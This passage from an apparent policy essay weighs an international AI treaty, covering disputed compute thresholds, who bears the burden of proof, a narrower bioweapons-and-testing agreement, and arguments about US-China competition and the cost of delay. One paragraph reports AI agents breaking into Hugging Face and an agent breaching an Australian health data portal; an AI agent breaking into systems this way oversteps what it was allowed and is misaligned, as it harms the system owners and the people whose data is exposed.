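The main objection is that the countries that matter most won't sign. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Chan calls an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Even supporters disagree about the terms: the proposals that Scholefield and colleagues review set the threshold for oversight anywhere from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP, a ten-thousandfold difference.

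They also disagree about whether developers should have to prove safety or regulators should have to prove danger. One proposal would make developers show that their models are safe. Another researcher, Righetti, expects policymakers to want proof of danger before they pause development, and suggests tests that could provide it, such as a trial of whether AI helps non-experts make a biological weapon. Current tests can't certify that a model is safe, so a treaty that required developers to prove safety might stop most frontier work, while one that required regulators to prove danger might stop very little.

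A narrower treaty looks more achievable. Amodei suggests starting with a ban on AI assistance for biological weapons and a requirement to test powerful models before release, then moving to a "speed limit" for AI systems that improve themselves. Governments would gain little by letting the public use AI to make a pathogen, so they should have little temptation to break the first agreement.

### The case against any limit

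Trump argues that strict rules would destroy economic value and that the United States has to win the AI race. Bessent calls a continued American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which he blames for any AI-based attack. On this view, a limit would weaken the United States, the more responsible side, and might not bind China.

Bessent's description leaves out incidents involving American AI. Nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, and Australia said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal, according to VOA. A lead over China doesn't protect a country from its own developers' mistakes. The argument about China is also much stronger against a unilateral slowdown than against a limit both countries accept and can verify.

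The benefits lost through delay are harder to dismiss, since better AI could bring new medicines and higher incomes sooner. Suppose AI would bring equal benefits every year for 50 years. A delay that removed one of those years would lose 2 percent of the total, so it would be worthwhile if the chance of a catastrophe destroying all the benefits fell by more than 2 percentage points as a result. The required reduction would be smaller if the catastrophe also killed people or destroyed what they already had. Amodei believes an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. Someone who thinks the risk is already below 2 percent, or that more time wouldn't help, could reasonably reject the delay.
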